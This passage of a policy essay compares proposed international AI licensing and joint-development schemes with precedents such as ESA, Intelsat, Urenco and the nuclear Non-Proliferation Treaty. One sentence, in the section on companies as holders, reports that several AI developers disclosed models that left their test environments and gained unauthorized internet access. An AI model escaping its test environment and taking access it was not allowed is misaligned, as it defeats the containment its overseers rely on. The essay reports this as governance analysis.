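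Suppose four states put $100 billion into an AI project, and the project awards the first $50 billion of contracts to the best bidders regardless of nationality. The last two columns show how much of the second $50 billion each state's companies must receive. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

| State | Pays | Wins in the first half | Coefficient at halfway | Must still win, if the minimum is 0.98 | Must still win, if the minimum is 0.8 |
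|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 25 | 1.25 | 14.2 | 7 |
| B | 30 | 15 | 1.00 | 14.4 | 9 |
| C | 20 | 8 | 0.80 | 11.6 | 8 |
| D | 10 | 2 | 0.40 | 7.8 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | | 48 | 30 |

The level of the guarantee matters much more than the principle of having one. With a minimum of 0.98, the project can award only $2 billion of the second half without regard to nationality, and State D's companies, which won 4% of the first half, must get almost 16% of the second. With a minimum of 0.8, the project can award $20 billion freely.

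### The reform debate

SatNews (2024) reports that the rule has often forced main contractors to choose subcontractors from a particular country, and that people in the industry often blame it for delays. SatNews gives no figure for the cost. In September 2024, Mario Draghi's report to the European Commission on competitiveness recommended phasing the rule out. France, which has a large launch industry, also pressed to revise the rule at ESA's ministerial meeting in November 2025, according to ISS Tracker's *Diverging priorities shape opening day of ESA Ministerial 2025* (2025).

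ESA's head, Josef Aschbacher, refused to abolish geographic return, calling it "a very fundamental rule," according to European Spaceflight's *ESA Director General Reaffirms Geo-Return Policy as "Fundamental"*. The argument for keeping it is that governments pay more when the money comes back to their own companies. Members pledged a record €22.3 billion at the November meeting (ESA (2025)), including €5 billion from Germany, €3.7 billion from France and €3.5 billion from Italy, according to the French aerospace association GIFAS (2025). But these pledges don't prove that the rule raised the money, since European governments had military reasons to spend more on space anyway.

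ESA has instead loosened the rule for some programs. In December 2024, Advanced Television's *ESA introduces Fair Return structure* reported that companies winning launch contracts could choose how to spend the money, with satellite contracts to follow. ESA also discussed a "fair contribution" system for a competition among new rocket companies. European Spaceflight's *Discussions Underway to Relax Geo-Return for European Launcher Challenge* explains that companies would form teams freely and states would then adjust their payments to match where the contracts went.

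Fair contribution adjusts the same ratio by changing what states pay instead of what their companies win. If contracts in the four-state example still went to the best bids, with half the work going to A and 4% to D, A would end up paying $50 billion and D $4 billion. If A refused to pay more than $40 billion, the whole project would shrink to $80 billion. If votes followed payments, A would gain votes simply because it already had the best companies. An AI coalition that included the United States would face an extreme form of this problem, because American companies would win most of the work.

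### Which AI work a coalition could spread out

Member states can divide some AI work among themselves, much as factories in different countries build parts of one satellite. Each could build power plants and data centers, collect data in its own languages, test models for dangerous abilities, or run the finished model for users. Having several members test the same model is an advantage, because separate teams may catch different flaws.

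The main training run is harder to divide because its chips constantly exchange results, and links between distant sites are slower than links within a building. A developer can spread a run over several sites, but this slows the run somewhat, and every site that holds the full model weights gives thieves another target. National quotas would also do more harm in a small research team than on a construction site, since a few unusually good researchers can make a large difference.

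Chips are a large part of the cost and come almost entirely from one Taiwanese manufacturer. ESA's formula counts only contracts that go to member states, so it excludes money spent elsewhere. If the four states spent $60 billion of their $100 billion on chips from outside the group, D's companies could expect $4 billion in contracts for D's $10 billion contribution, even with a perfect coefficient.

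ESA's founding convention (FCDO 1981) requires all members to take part in certain activities and to share fixed common costs. An AI coalition could similarly fund training, security and safety testing from a common budget and hire the best people for them regardless of nationality. It could apply a return coefficient to the rest of its work.

### How Intelsat shared ownership and votes

In 1964, the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia formed Intelsat to own and manage a global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a useful precedent for AI because satellites, like AI, were mainly commercial but strategically important.

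The United States had the technology and money to build the network alone. It took on partners because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union in developing countries, and because other countries would have to build ground stations or let Americans build them. European governments considered threatening to set up a rival system, realized their technology wasn't good enough, and negotiated for the best terms they could get.

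Members of the satellite system invested capital and in exchange received a financial return, satellite service, and free access to the inventions and technical data. Each member's share of the votes depended on its expected use of the system, estimated from telephone traffic, and the United States received 60.1%. As more countries joined, the founders' shares shrank in proportion, but the newcomers could never hold more than 17% in total, and the American share could not fall below 50.5%.

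The United States could have outvoted all its allies under a simple majority rule, so fourteen kinds of important decision required the American votes plus another 12.5%. For some of these, including budgets and contracts, the extra 12.5% dropped to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5%, so the United States could wait 60 days and then pass these decisions without any European votes, but it still needed some allied support. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

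Intelsat also had a milder version of geographic return. Members received contracts in proportion to their investment only if their companies matched competitors on price and quality. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system and hired other companies to build it. The network covered every inhabited continent by 1969, five years after the agreement.

The Americans got favorable terms in Intelsat quickly by promising to renegotiate them. The permanent agreement took effect in 1973 and capped the US vote at 40%, however much Americans used the system. It also moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat over the following six years. This is unusual evidence that a dominant state will give up a majority, but Intelsat was a communications business with no control over military satellites, which armed forces built separately. The United States would presumably have been more reluctant to share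 control of a weapon.

### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill's plan for an international project, which Forethought published in January 2026, applies this model to AGI. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making chips. Other countries and very large companies could join later by buying equity. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join.

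| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founding members | 15% in total | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% in total | Unclear for non-members |
| Later investors | 23% in total, sold in stages | Countries only |

The 10% reserve raises the questions of fairness that Barbados and India illustrated earlier. Control depends more on the other 90%.

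Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members (six of nine). These decisions include which company does the work, what goals and limits it trains into the model, when to deploy a model or release its weights, and whether a country is in good standing. The project's safety policy would also need two-thirds of the votes. The size and timing of training runs are not listed as major decisions, so the United States would set them within that policy.

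The United States could meet the two-thirds rule alone, because companies' shares carry no votes. If all the equity carried votes, it would need another 14.7 percentage points, nearly everything the other founders hold. But if companies bought the entire 23%, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%. It would have the same majority at the start, before anyone had bought any of that equity. The other founders would then depend entirely on the rule that six of the nine must agree, which MacAskill's draft treaty text omits. A coalition that copied the plan should write that rule into the treaty or cap the votes of any one member, as Intelsat did in 1973.

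The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. It would own the resulting models. MacAskill wants the project to have a large enough lead that it can slow down at dangerous moments, and accepts that the extra money would bring AGI sooner.

He also includes physical safeguards against an American takeover. Half the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding member could trigger kill switches in the data centers. If technically possible, the project would encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless six founders agreed. This would also protect against theft. If each founder had an independent 5% chance per year of losing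 its part, the chance that thieves could collect six in one year would be about one in a million. However, a model normally has to be decrypted in the memory of the chips that run it, so the split protects a stored copy well but not one in daily use at an American data center.

The timetable is another weakness. Members would sign an interim treaty and agree on permanent terms within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's members renegotiated while the United States still wanted their cooperation, but these allies could be renegotiating with a country that had AGI on its territory and no longer needed their chips. Kill switches are meant to keep the allies from losing their leverage. Another Forethought article, on how middle powers can keep their influence, describes allies that supply chips in exchange for access to frontier models and could destroy American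 data centers if the United States cut them off. The United States might not believe such a drastic threat over a minor breach, such as slower access or higher prices.

MacAskill thinks the United States might accept these limits to share the cost, attract foreign researchers and get priority access to chips. The allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, and he suggests they form a coalition before approaching Washington. He is tentative about all of this, and worries about bureaucracy and concentrated power.

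The main version of the plan gives the project a monopoly by having members ban all frontier training outside it. Countries that train frontier models anyway lose access to AI-related trade. The draft treaty is less strict. It lets members train models above 10^27 FLOP if the project approves and can verify that the model won't be able to meaningfully automate AI research. Under this licensing system, the project decides whether other developers may compete with it.

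In the six-license case, an independent authority would make that decision, and the project would be one license holder among six. A coalition could still adopt the split weights, the kill switches and the agreement of six founders. But a pooled license adds a separate holder only if no member can run the project alone, so the authority should count this license as American because 52% of the votes would be American.

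### Urenco and Eurodif

Uranium enrichment produces fuel for power stations and, if taken further, material for bombs. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in 1970 to develop enrichment centrifuges together, and their company, Urenco, still sells enriched uranium to power companies around the world. A committee of the three governments supervises Urenco and must agree on sensitive matters such as sharing the technology.

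Urenco has an enrichment plant in each of the three countries, so no partner depends entirely on another's goodwill for its supply. It has also provided centrifuges for plants in the United States and France under "black box" terms, which let the host country produce enriched uranium without learning how the machines work. An AI coalition might similarly run its model in sealed hardware on each member's territory, so that members could use the model locally without being able to copy the weights.

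Secrets still escaped in the 1970s, when Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer working for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs that Pakistan later used in its nuclear weapons program. A strict return rule would make this kind of theft more likely, because it would spread sensitive contracts among more companies in more countries, including some chosen only for their location.

Eurodif was a French-led enrichment company with European partners and a single plant, at Tricastin in southern France. In 1975, Iran acquired an indirect 10% stake, which entitled it to 10% of the output, and lent $1 billion toward the plant. After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government stopped its payments. It later asked for its uranium, and France refused. The two countries settled their financial dispute in 1991. Iran remained a shareholder but never received any enriched uranium from the plant.

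Iran had abandoned its side of the deal first, so France did not simply break a promise. Still, Iran's shares gave it no way to get uranium from a plant in France without the French government's permission. A state with a tenth of an AI project would be in the same position if all the data centers were abroad. It could lose access even faster, as foreign users of Anthropic's models discovered in June 2026. A contractual right to use the model is therefore worth much less than a right backed by computing power at home.

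### A middle-power coalition in late 2026

Middle powers are countries with considerable wealth or influence that are not superpowers. Many of them now want to act together on AI, but so far they have mostly agreed to supervise it rather than build it.

Leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission, 22 people in all, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on September 21. They asked for mandatory testing before release, shared reporting of serious incidents, and work toward an international institution that could set standards and verify compliance. By the end of October, more than 30 leaders had endorsed the call, according to PYMNTS. Only four of MacAskill's nine founding countries (Australia, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands) were among the original signatories. Japan and South Korea, which have much of the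 chip industry's leverage, were not.

LaForge and Orr, who want middle powers to attach safety conditions to market access, also suggest that governments pool money for safety research, share testing facilities and monitor incidents jointly. They want a common agenda by the Geneva AI summit in June 2027. These measures don't require a jointly owned developer, although such a developer would benefit from shared laboratories and testers.

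France led a separate "Paris call" in November. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* counts six countries and ten companies among the call's backers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Canada's Cohere. The companies promised to allow some independent testing and to shut systems down when things go wrong. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign. The declaration is voluntary, and a law professor quoted in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* expects it to fail unless regulators follow it up.

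Canada has gone furthest toward joint development. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, called in the autumn for like-minded countries to form coalitions to build AI as well as govern it, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). Britain could be an important partner because of its testing expertise, and it will hold the G20 presidency in 2027. But Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks global guardrails still need the United States and China to take part.

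Money is the first obstacle to a joint developer. Leicht estimated that a frontier project run by allied democracies would cost about $500 billion over four years, according to Reed (2026), who interviewed him for a podcast. The G7 countries other than the United States could afford that. But they would have to borrow for a speculative venture with no business case, and the United States might press them to stop. Leicht thinks the project probably won't happen. ESA's members, who have worked together for half a century, pledged less than a tenth as much per year as the project would need.

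The available developers are also small. In October, Canada said it would invest up to $1.6 billion in Cohere, which had announced a merger with the German company Aleph Alpha in April (Global News' *Ottawa to invest up to $1.6B in Canadian AI firm Cohere*). That is about 0.3% of Leicht's figure, or less if the amount is in Canadian dollars. In return, Cohere promised to keep its headquarters in Canada, create at least 1,000 jobs there and commit at least $1.7 billion to computing infrastructure by 2030. Even if Cohere spent all $1.7 billion on chips at $30,000 each, it would get about 57,000 chips, less than 5% of the number Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Canada secured the headquarters and the jobs before any joint project existed, which shows how early geographic return appears in a partnership.

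Cohere's chief executive says the company is one of the few building frontier AI at a global scale. Head Topics' *Canada Invests Up to $1.6 Billion in Cohere AI, Gains Ownership Stake* reports a valuation of $36 billion and 300 customers. Those figures show that Cohere is a serious business, but not that its models are near the frontier. Mistral, the other obvious candidate, would first have to improve its safety practices and decide whether to stop publishing its weights.

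A coalition that included the Netherlands and South Korea could have strong bargaining power, because the Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips and South Korea leads in memory. But neither country can replace American chip designs or Taiwanese manufacturing, and all the countries outside the United States and China together have only about 18% of the world's AI compute. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that middle powers can't match the United States or China across the whole industry and shouldn't try to become self-sufficient. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) recommends that they compete in using frontier AI in their governments and economies.

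This suggests that no middle-power coalition could supply its own developer for a pooled license in the next few years, though a coalition might be able to hire an existing developer. In the six-license case, four developers pass the safety tests but get no license. A coalition with a pooled license could offer one of them a contract, as MacAskill's project would, and save the years it takes to assemble a research team.

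As with a reserved license, the coalition would need to own the weights, hold them on its members' territory and employ enough engineers to continue the work if the company left. The company's home government could still stop the company from sending staff or technology abroad. The United States and China would therefore have to accept the arrangement during the treaty negotiations, and the other states would have the most leverage to demand this before they signed.

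## The bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

A state with no license and no share in a pooled one would have to promise not to develop frontier AI. The largest precedent for such a promise is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Most states agreed under it not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks, an exchange often called the grand bargain.

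### The exchange by article

| Article | What it requires | Nearest equivalent under AI licensing |
|---|---|---|
| II | Non-nuclear-weapon states must not make or acquire nuclear weapons | States without a license do not train frontier models |
| III | They must accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and no member may export nuclear material to them without it | Inspectors visit data centers, and exporters sell chips only to inspected states |
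| IV | All members have a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and those able to share technology must help | States without a license get access to AI or its proceeds |
| VI | All members must negotiate in good faith toward ending the arms race and disarming | States with licenses negotiate limits on their own developers |
| IX | A nuclear-weapon state is one that exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967 | Only developers active before a set date can hold a license |

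The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had tested a nuclear device by the cut-off date. India first tested one in 1974, so under the treaty it can never be a nuclear-weapon state. A country cannot earn that status through good conduct, and any amendment needs the consent of all five states that already have it.

The treaty defines the duties of non-nuclear states more precisely than those of the five nuclear-weapon states. Inspectors can check whether a non-nuclear state is keeping its promise under Article II not to acquire nuclear weapons. Article VI, which covers disarmament, has no deadline or inspector, and the nuclear-weapon states don't have to accept the inspections in Article III. The treaty originally had a 25-year term, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. Non-nuclear states thereby lost the chance to refuse another extension if disarmament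 stalled, although any member may leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests.

An AI treaty that copied Article IX, with a cut-off at the end of 2026, would probably recognize only the United States and China, since no other state has a developer that meets even the lenient entry criteria.

### Whether each side was paid

Non-nuclear states have mostly kept their promise. In 1963, President John F. Kennedy predicted that there would be 15 to 25 nuclear powers within a decade, and there are nine today. The treaty doesn't deserve all the credit, according to Minval Politika's Russian translation of a *Foreign Affairs* article. South Korea and Taiwan abandoned early weapons programs under heavy American pressure. The cost deterred Sweden and Switzerland, and Argentina and Brazil changed course after becoming democracies. South Africa built six warheads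 and dismantled them as apartheid ended. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were determined enough to resist outside pressure and build nuclear weapons.

The treaty itself seems to have had some effect. Many of the states that joined had no interest in the bomb anyway, so in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to separate the treaty's influence from its members' motives. They still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

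The treaty's non-nuclear members have benefited unevenly from peaceful nuclear technology. Only about 30 countries have nuclear power stations, so most of the 186 non-nuclear members have none, though many have received help with radiation therapy or crop research. Exporters also became more cautious after India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In response, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts sales of the most sensitive equipment.

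Disarmament is the most disputed part of the bargain. The world had about 70,000 warheads at the peak in the mid-1980s and 12,241 in January 2025, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures reported in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). This fall of more than four-fifths resulted more from the end of the Cold War and talks between Washington and Moscow than from pressure by non-nuclear states. Some arsenals are now growing, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

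Non-nuclear states may have gained most from each other's commitment not to acquire nuclear weapons. According to an essay on the Council on Foreign Relations website, countries stay in the non-proliferation system because they feel safer with it, though American power accounts for much of this feeling. Brazil is safer if Argentina has no bomb, whatever the five nuclear-weapon states do. Ukraine did not get lasting security. It gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory and joined the treaty in 1994, with assurances from Russia, Britain and the United States that they would respect its borders, but Russia seized Crimea twenty years later.

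### States outside the treaty and the exemption for India

Outlook India's *UN Nuclear Treaty Conference Ends Without Consensus Amid US-Iran Clash* puts the treaty's membership at 191 states. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The count still includes North Korea because the members have never agreed on whether its withdrawal was valid.

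North Korea's case shows a weakness in the exit clause, since a state can acquire nuclear technology as a member and then leave. An AI treaty could require a departing state to return or disable the chips it imported as a member, but the state's engineers would still know how to train a model.

India benefited from staying out of the treaty. In 2008, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted it from the rule that a buyer without recognized nuclear-weapon status must open all its nuclear facilities to inspection. India agreed to inspections of its civilian reactors, kept its military ones closed and repeated its voluntary pledge not to test. Supporters said this put more reactors under inspection and rewarded a country that had not spread nuclear technology. Critics said India now had the benefits of Article IV without renouncing nuclear weapons under Article II, and that imported fuel would free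 its own uranium for bombs. If a large market refused to join a licensing treaty for AI, chip exporters would be similarly tempted to exempt it, and one exemption would make every other state's promise look like a poor deal.

India objected to the treaty over status as well as trade. After India tested weapons in May 1998, Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser to its prime minister, published the essay *Against Nuclear Apartheid* in Foreign Affairs. He argued that the treaty's indefinite extension in 1995 had made the nuclear powers' privilege permanent, and that India could not accept a system in which nuclear weapons were legitimate for only five countries.

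Defenders of the treaty usually reply that a world with nine nuclear powers is safer than one with thirty, even if the list of nine is arbitrary. The treaty also did not create the inequality, since the five nuclear-weapon states it recognizes already had their weapons. This defense would be weaker for AI licensing if the authority relied on a cut-off date, because the authority could have used safety standards that developers from any country might meet. A cap on licenses would still exclude some developers that met the standards, but if licenses expired, those developers would get another chance, which India never had under Article IX.

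### Three failed review conferences

The NPT's members hold a review conference about every five years and adopt its final document by consensus. They last agreed on one in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States blocked the document in 2015 over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and Russia blocked it in 2022 over references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant.

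The 2026 conference ended in New York on May 22, after four weeks of talks among 130 states. Its president, the Vietnamese diplomat Do Hung Viet, did not put the eight-page draft to the members because he saw that they disagreed on it. One important obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told the Arms Control Association that the United States insisted on it. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites under IAEA safeguards. The United States criticized Iran for keeping inspectors out of the bombed facilities. Hoping for a deal, negotiators had already weakened the text by removing any expression of concern about North Korea and a direct call for a successor to New START.

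Viet called a third failed review conference "disastrous for this regime." Russia's foreign ministry did not regard the failure as a tragedy, according to the state news agency RIA Novosti (2026). Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, argues that all three conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue and that review conferences should not focus on such issues. The problem is wider than Iran, however. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, finds continuing divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

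The treaty survives these failures because its basic duties don't depend on a new document. An AI licensing treaty could not go sixteen years without an agreed update, because its thresholds and safety tests would become outdated much sooner. It should let a technical body or a large majority revise them, and keep disputes about particular countries out of that process.

### Civilian nuclear aid and weapons programs

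The treaty offers non-nuclear states peaceful nuclear technology in return for not building weapons, but that technology may also help them build weapons. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Fuhrmann tested this with data on more than 2,000 agreements between 1950 and 2000 in which one country promised another civilian nuclear help. After allowing for other influences such as security threats, he found that countries that received more help were more likely to start a weapons program and to acquire a weapon, especially if they faced military threats after receiving it. He argues that civilian aid supplies equipment and trained people, which makes a later weapons program cheaper and more tempting.

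*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, examines aid from the IAEA itself. The agency's technical cooperation program supports projects ranging from cancer treatment to the fuel cycle, the production and processing of nuclear fuel. Brown and Kaplow studied states' decisions since 1972 and found that those receiving fuel-cycle aid were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is troubling because the IAEA also inspects these states to make sure they aren't pursuing such weapons.

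Neither study proves that aid causes proliferation. A government that secretly wants a bomb has a reason to ask for civilian help first, which would produce the same pattern. Few countries have started a weapons program, so a few doubtful cases can change the result. Alexander Montgomery and Scott Sagan discuss this problem in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation* (2009).

Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) offers a more direct rebuttal. It found that countries with nuclear energy programs had not been significantly more likely to pursue weapons. Miller accepts that these programs increase a country's technical ability, but argues that they also attract foreign attention, which makes a secret weapons effort easier to detect, and make the country more vulnerable to sanctions because it depends on foreign fuel and parts. Miller and Fuhrmann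 could both be right, because Fuhrmann studied aid agreements, and a country can sign many of those without building a power station.

If the type of aid matters, the closest AI equivalent of fuel-cycle aid would be large shipments of chips, along with training in how to build frontier models. A treaty that offered states this aid would give them the means to break it. If Miller's argument is right, continued dependence on foreign chips could offset some of that danger.

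### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

The Secure Chips Agreement in Belfield's plan is based on Article III of the NPT. Its members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that the plan's International AI Agency had found compliant with its safeguards. To comply, a state would have to regulate frontier training and track its own chips. A state that failed could try again later.

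He would introduce the agreement in four phases. Each advanced chip would first get a unique identity in a registry, which could begin with reports from six companies. Each owner would then be responsible for its chips until it passed them on, and auditors would make random checks. In the third phase, manufacturers would add security features to the chips, such as a way to verify their location. Members would withhold chips from states outside the system only in the last phase.

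The agreement would need few members, because the companies that control the main steps of chip production are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. It would also affect few products. Belfield and his co-authors estimated that fewer than one in 400,000 chips were the most advanced AI chips. States could not escape the agreement by stockpiling, since chips fall behind the frontier within a few years.

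Belfield acknowledges that critics may say the agreement creates the same unfair divide as the NPT, and that Gulf states might resent it. The agreement would be fairer than Article IX in one respect, because a state could qualify at any time. Belfield also accepts that China might see the agreement as hostile, but he replies that American export controls already denied China advanced chips when he wrote in 2024, and that the agreement would give China a way to regain access.

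The agreement could help a licensing authority enforce its decisions, but it could not allocate licenses. If twenty states met the safeguards and licenses were capped at six, at least fourteen of those states could buy chips but not use them for frontier training. The authority would need to limit what those chips could do or inspect how their owners used them.

### The NPT+ option

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, compare several ways to govern military technology. Under one of these, which they call NPT+, states stop a technology from spreading and agree on norms for its use. They think NPT+ may be a necessary foundation for governing AI, because it is the only multilateral option with a strong historical precedent for powerful military technology. They find no clear example of major powers restricting the development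 of such a technology when they had no ready substitute.

They don't claim that NPT+ would be enough, and they doubt that it would work as well for AI as it has for nuclear weapons. They also consider intrusive verification and an international monopoly, and conclude that it is too early to tell which option would be most feasible.

For licensing, the main limitation of NPT+ is that it addresses the spread and use of a technology, while much of the accident risk comes from developers that already have it. If the United States and China kept everyone else out but raced each other, other countries would have kept their promise and still be exposed to a catastrophe. A licensing treaty would have to restrict development by its most powerful members, and Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear precedent for that.

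### Separating peaceful AI from dangerous AI

Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons from the nuclear comparison. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two of the comparison's best-known critics, argue in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) that AI is a general-purpose technology, while the most important geopolitical use of nuclear technology is a weapon. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, so a country can give up most nuclear technology and still prosper, whereas giving up AI would affect almost every industry.

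The NPT depends on being able to share a peaceful form of the technology without sharing the dangerous one, and even nuclear technology only partly allows this. Power stations typically use uranium enriched to about 4%, while weapons use about 90%. Producing a kilogram of 90% uranium takes about 193 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort, if the plant's waste contains 0.3% of the fissile isotope. About 143 of those units, or 74%, go into reaching 4%. A country with a large fuel plant can therefore already do most of the enrichment work needed for a weapon, so inspectors have to keep checking that it stops at fuel-grade uranium.

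Uranium enriched to 4% can't explode, but a capable AI model has no comparable safe grade, because the same weights can serve good and bad purposes. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug company whose researchers used AI to search for toxic molecules. Within a few hours they found 40,000 possible toxins, many of which the software predicted would be far deadlier than the nerve agent VX.

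Controlling access can still separate the safe uses of AI from the dangerous ones. If a developer keeps the weights and lets foreigners use the model over the internet, it can refuse dangerous requests and shut out abusers. This is like exporting electricity instead of a reactor. But the filters are imperfect, and the supplier can cut off honest users too, as Washington did in June 2026. For a licensing treaty, the first premise holds only if the states without licenses accept a service they don't control.

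### Tracking the key input

IAEA inspectors compare a country's records with the nuclear material they find, and a shortfall suggests that someone has diverted the missing material. Belfield thinks inspectors could track AI chips as they track uranium, because chip production is so concentrated. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, while each of the dual-use goods on one nuclear export list has between six and 59. Inspectors can use timed puzzles to check both whether a chip is in use and where it is. If the chip were 7,500 kilometers farther away than its owner claimed, its reply would take at least 50 milliseconds longer, because no signal travels faster than light.

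Horowitz and Kahn reply that AI has no input as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium. Smugglers have moved large numbers of chips to China, Chinese companies may eventually learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. They regard the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only while outsiders can't get the material elsewhere.

Belfield wrote in 2024 that smuggling was relatively small and insignificant, but by the end of 2025 smuggled chips were a substantial part of China's computing power. Later evidence does support his doubt that China would soon replace foreign chips, since Huawei's output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's. Export controls can therefore limit how much a country trains, but too many chips are smuggled for the controls to guarantee that it trains nothing dangerous.

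Tracking chips also does little once a model exists. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte portable drive. An inventory can reveal that uranium is missing, but it would not reveal that a model had been copied, because the original stays in place. The second premise is therefore partly true of training a model but mostly false of possessing one.

### Companies as holders

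Governments built the bomb and still keep it under military guard, whereas private companies develop frontier AI. Gibbons, writing in War on the Rocks in September 2026, compares the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons with the power of AI executives to release a model. Voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an illegal order, but the executives answer to investors and have no democratic mandate. Gibbons adds that governments guard nuclear weapons to keep others from getting them, while AI companies earn money by distributing their models widely.

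This objection is serious for a treaty that assumes governments know what their developers are doing, but less so for licensing, which exists partly to give governments that knowledge and control. The NPT reaches private firms through their governments, which must open peaceful nuclear activities to inspection whoever runs them. A sponsoring state could likewise open an AI developer to inspection. LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks, and a state can hardly answer for companies it doesn't yet regulate.

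A harder problem is that licensing would put the most intrusive inspections inside the United States and China. The NPT requires only non-nuclear states to accept inspections of their nuclear facilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the great powers have never submitted to monitoring as invasive as the IAEA's in smaller countries.

The Foreign Affairs article that Minval Politika translated adds that governments lack the fear that Hiroshima produced. It says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all recently reported models that left their test environments and gained unauthorized internet access. (This casts doubt on whether Google and Meta could meet the strict entry criteria.) But such incidents have not done large-scale damage and seem remote to most people, so they may not create lasting support for inspections. The article still concludes that the world can't wait for a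 catastrophe before acting.

### Compensating states without licenses

Horowitz and Kahn also argue that a nuclear weapon's value is binary, because even a crude bomb changes how other countries treat its owner. The value of AI rises gradually with its performance. This could make compensation easier, since a state with access to the second-best models would still have most of the economic benefits. If the gap between those models and the best ones kept widening, however, compensation that seemed fair when the state signed could be inadequate five years later. An AI treaty would need to adjust the compensation as models improved, while Article IV has stayed the same since 1968.

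Most states also have less to give up than the NPT's members did. Sweden could probably have built a bomb, so its promise not to was worth something to its neighbors. A promise from Nauru not to build a frontier model would add little to anyone's safety, because Nauru could not build one anyway. The states with licenses would have no strong self-interested reason to offer anything in return for it. They would have more reason to reward help with enforcement, such as refusing smuggled chips, admitting inspectors to data centers and joining trade restrictions against violators.

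That help would also give states without licenses a better way than the NPT offers to hold licensed states to their side of the bargain. A non-nuclear state that left the NPT to protest slow disarmament would lose access to nuclear trade and alarm its neighbors. An AI treaty could instead let states without licenses suspend specified enforcement duties if the promised payments stopped, while keeping them bound by their promise not to train frontier models. Malaysia, for example, could stop enforcing trade restrictions without allowing an unlicensed training run in Johor. A country with little trade and no data centers would have much less leverage and would need to act together with others.

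## Benefits instead of licenses

Most countries could not use a frontier license even if the authority reserved one for them, so a licensing treaty would have to offer them something else. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) defines benefit-sharing as any effort to speed up other countries' access to what AI produces, and describes three forms it could take: resources for developing AI, access to finished models, and money. Some supporters of benefit-sharing want to reduce poverty or help countries build their own technology. A licensing authority would also want to give states a reason to forgo frontier training.

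### Resources for developing AI

These resources are computing power, skilled people, data, and knowledge of how to train models. Dennis and colleagues suggest sharing computing power through a common pool, much as countries share the physics laboratory CERN, or through subsidies for chips and cloud services. They are more doubtful about helping poor countries make chips, which takes a lot of capital and experience. Some of these countries could, however, package chips or run data centers.

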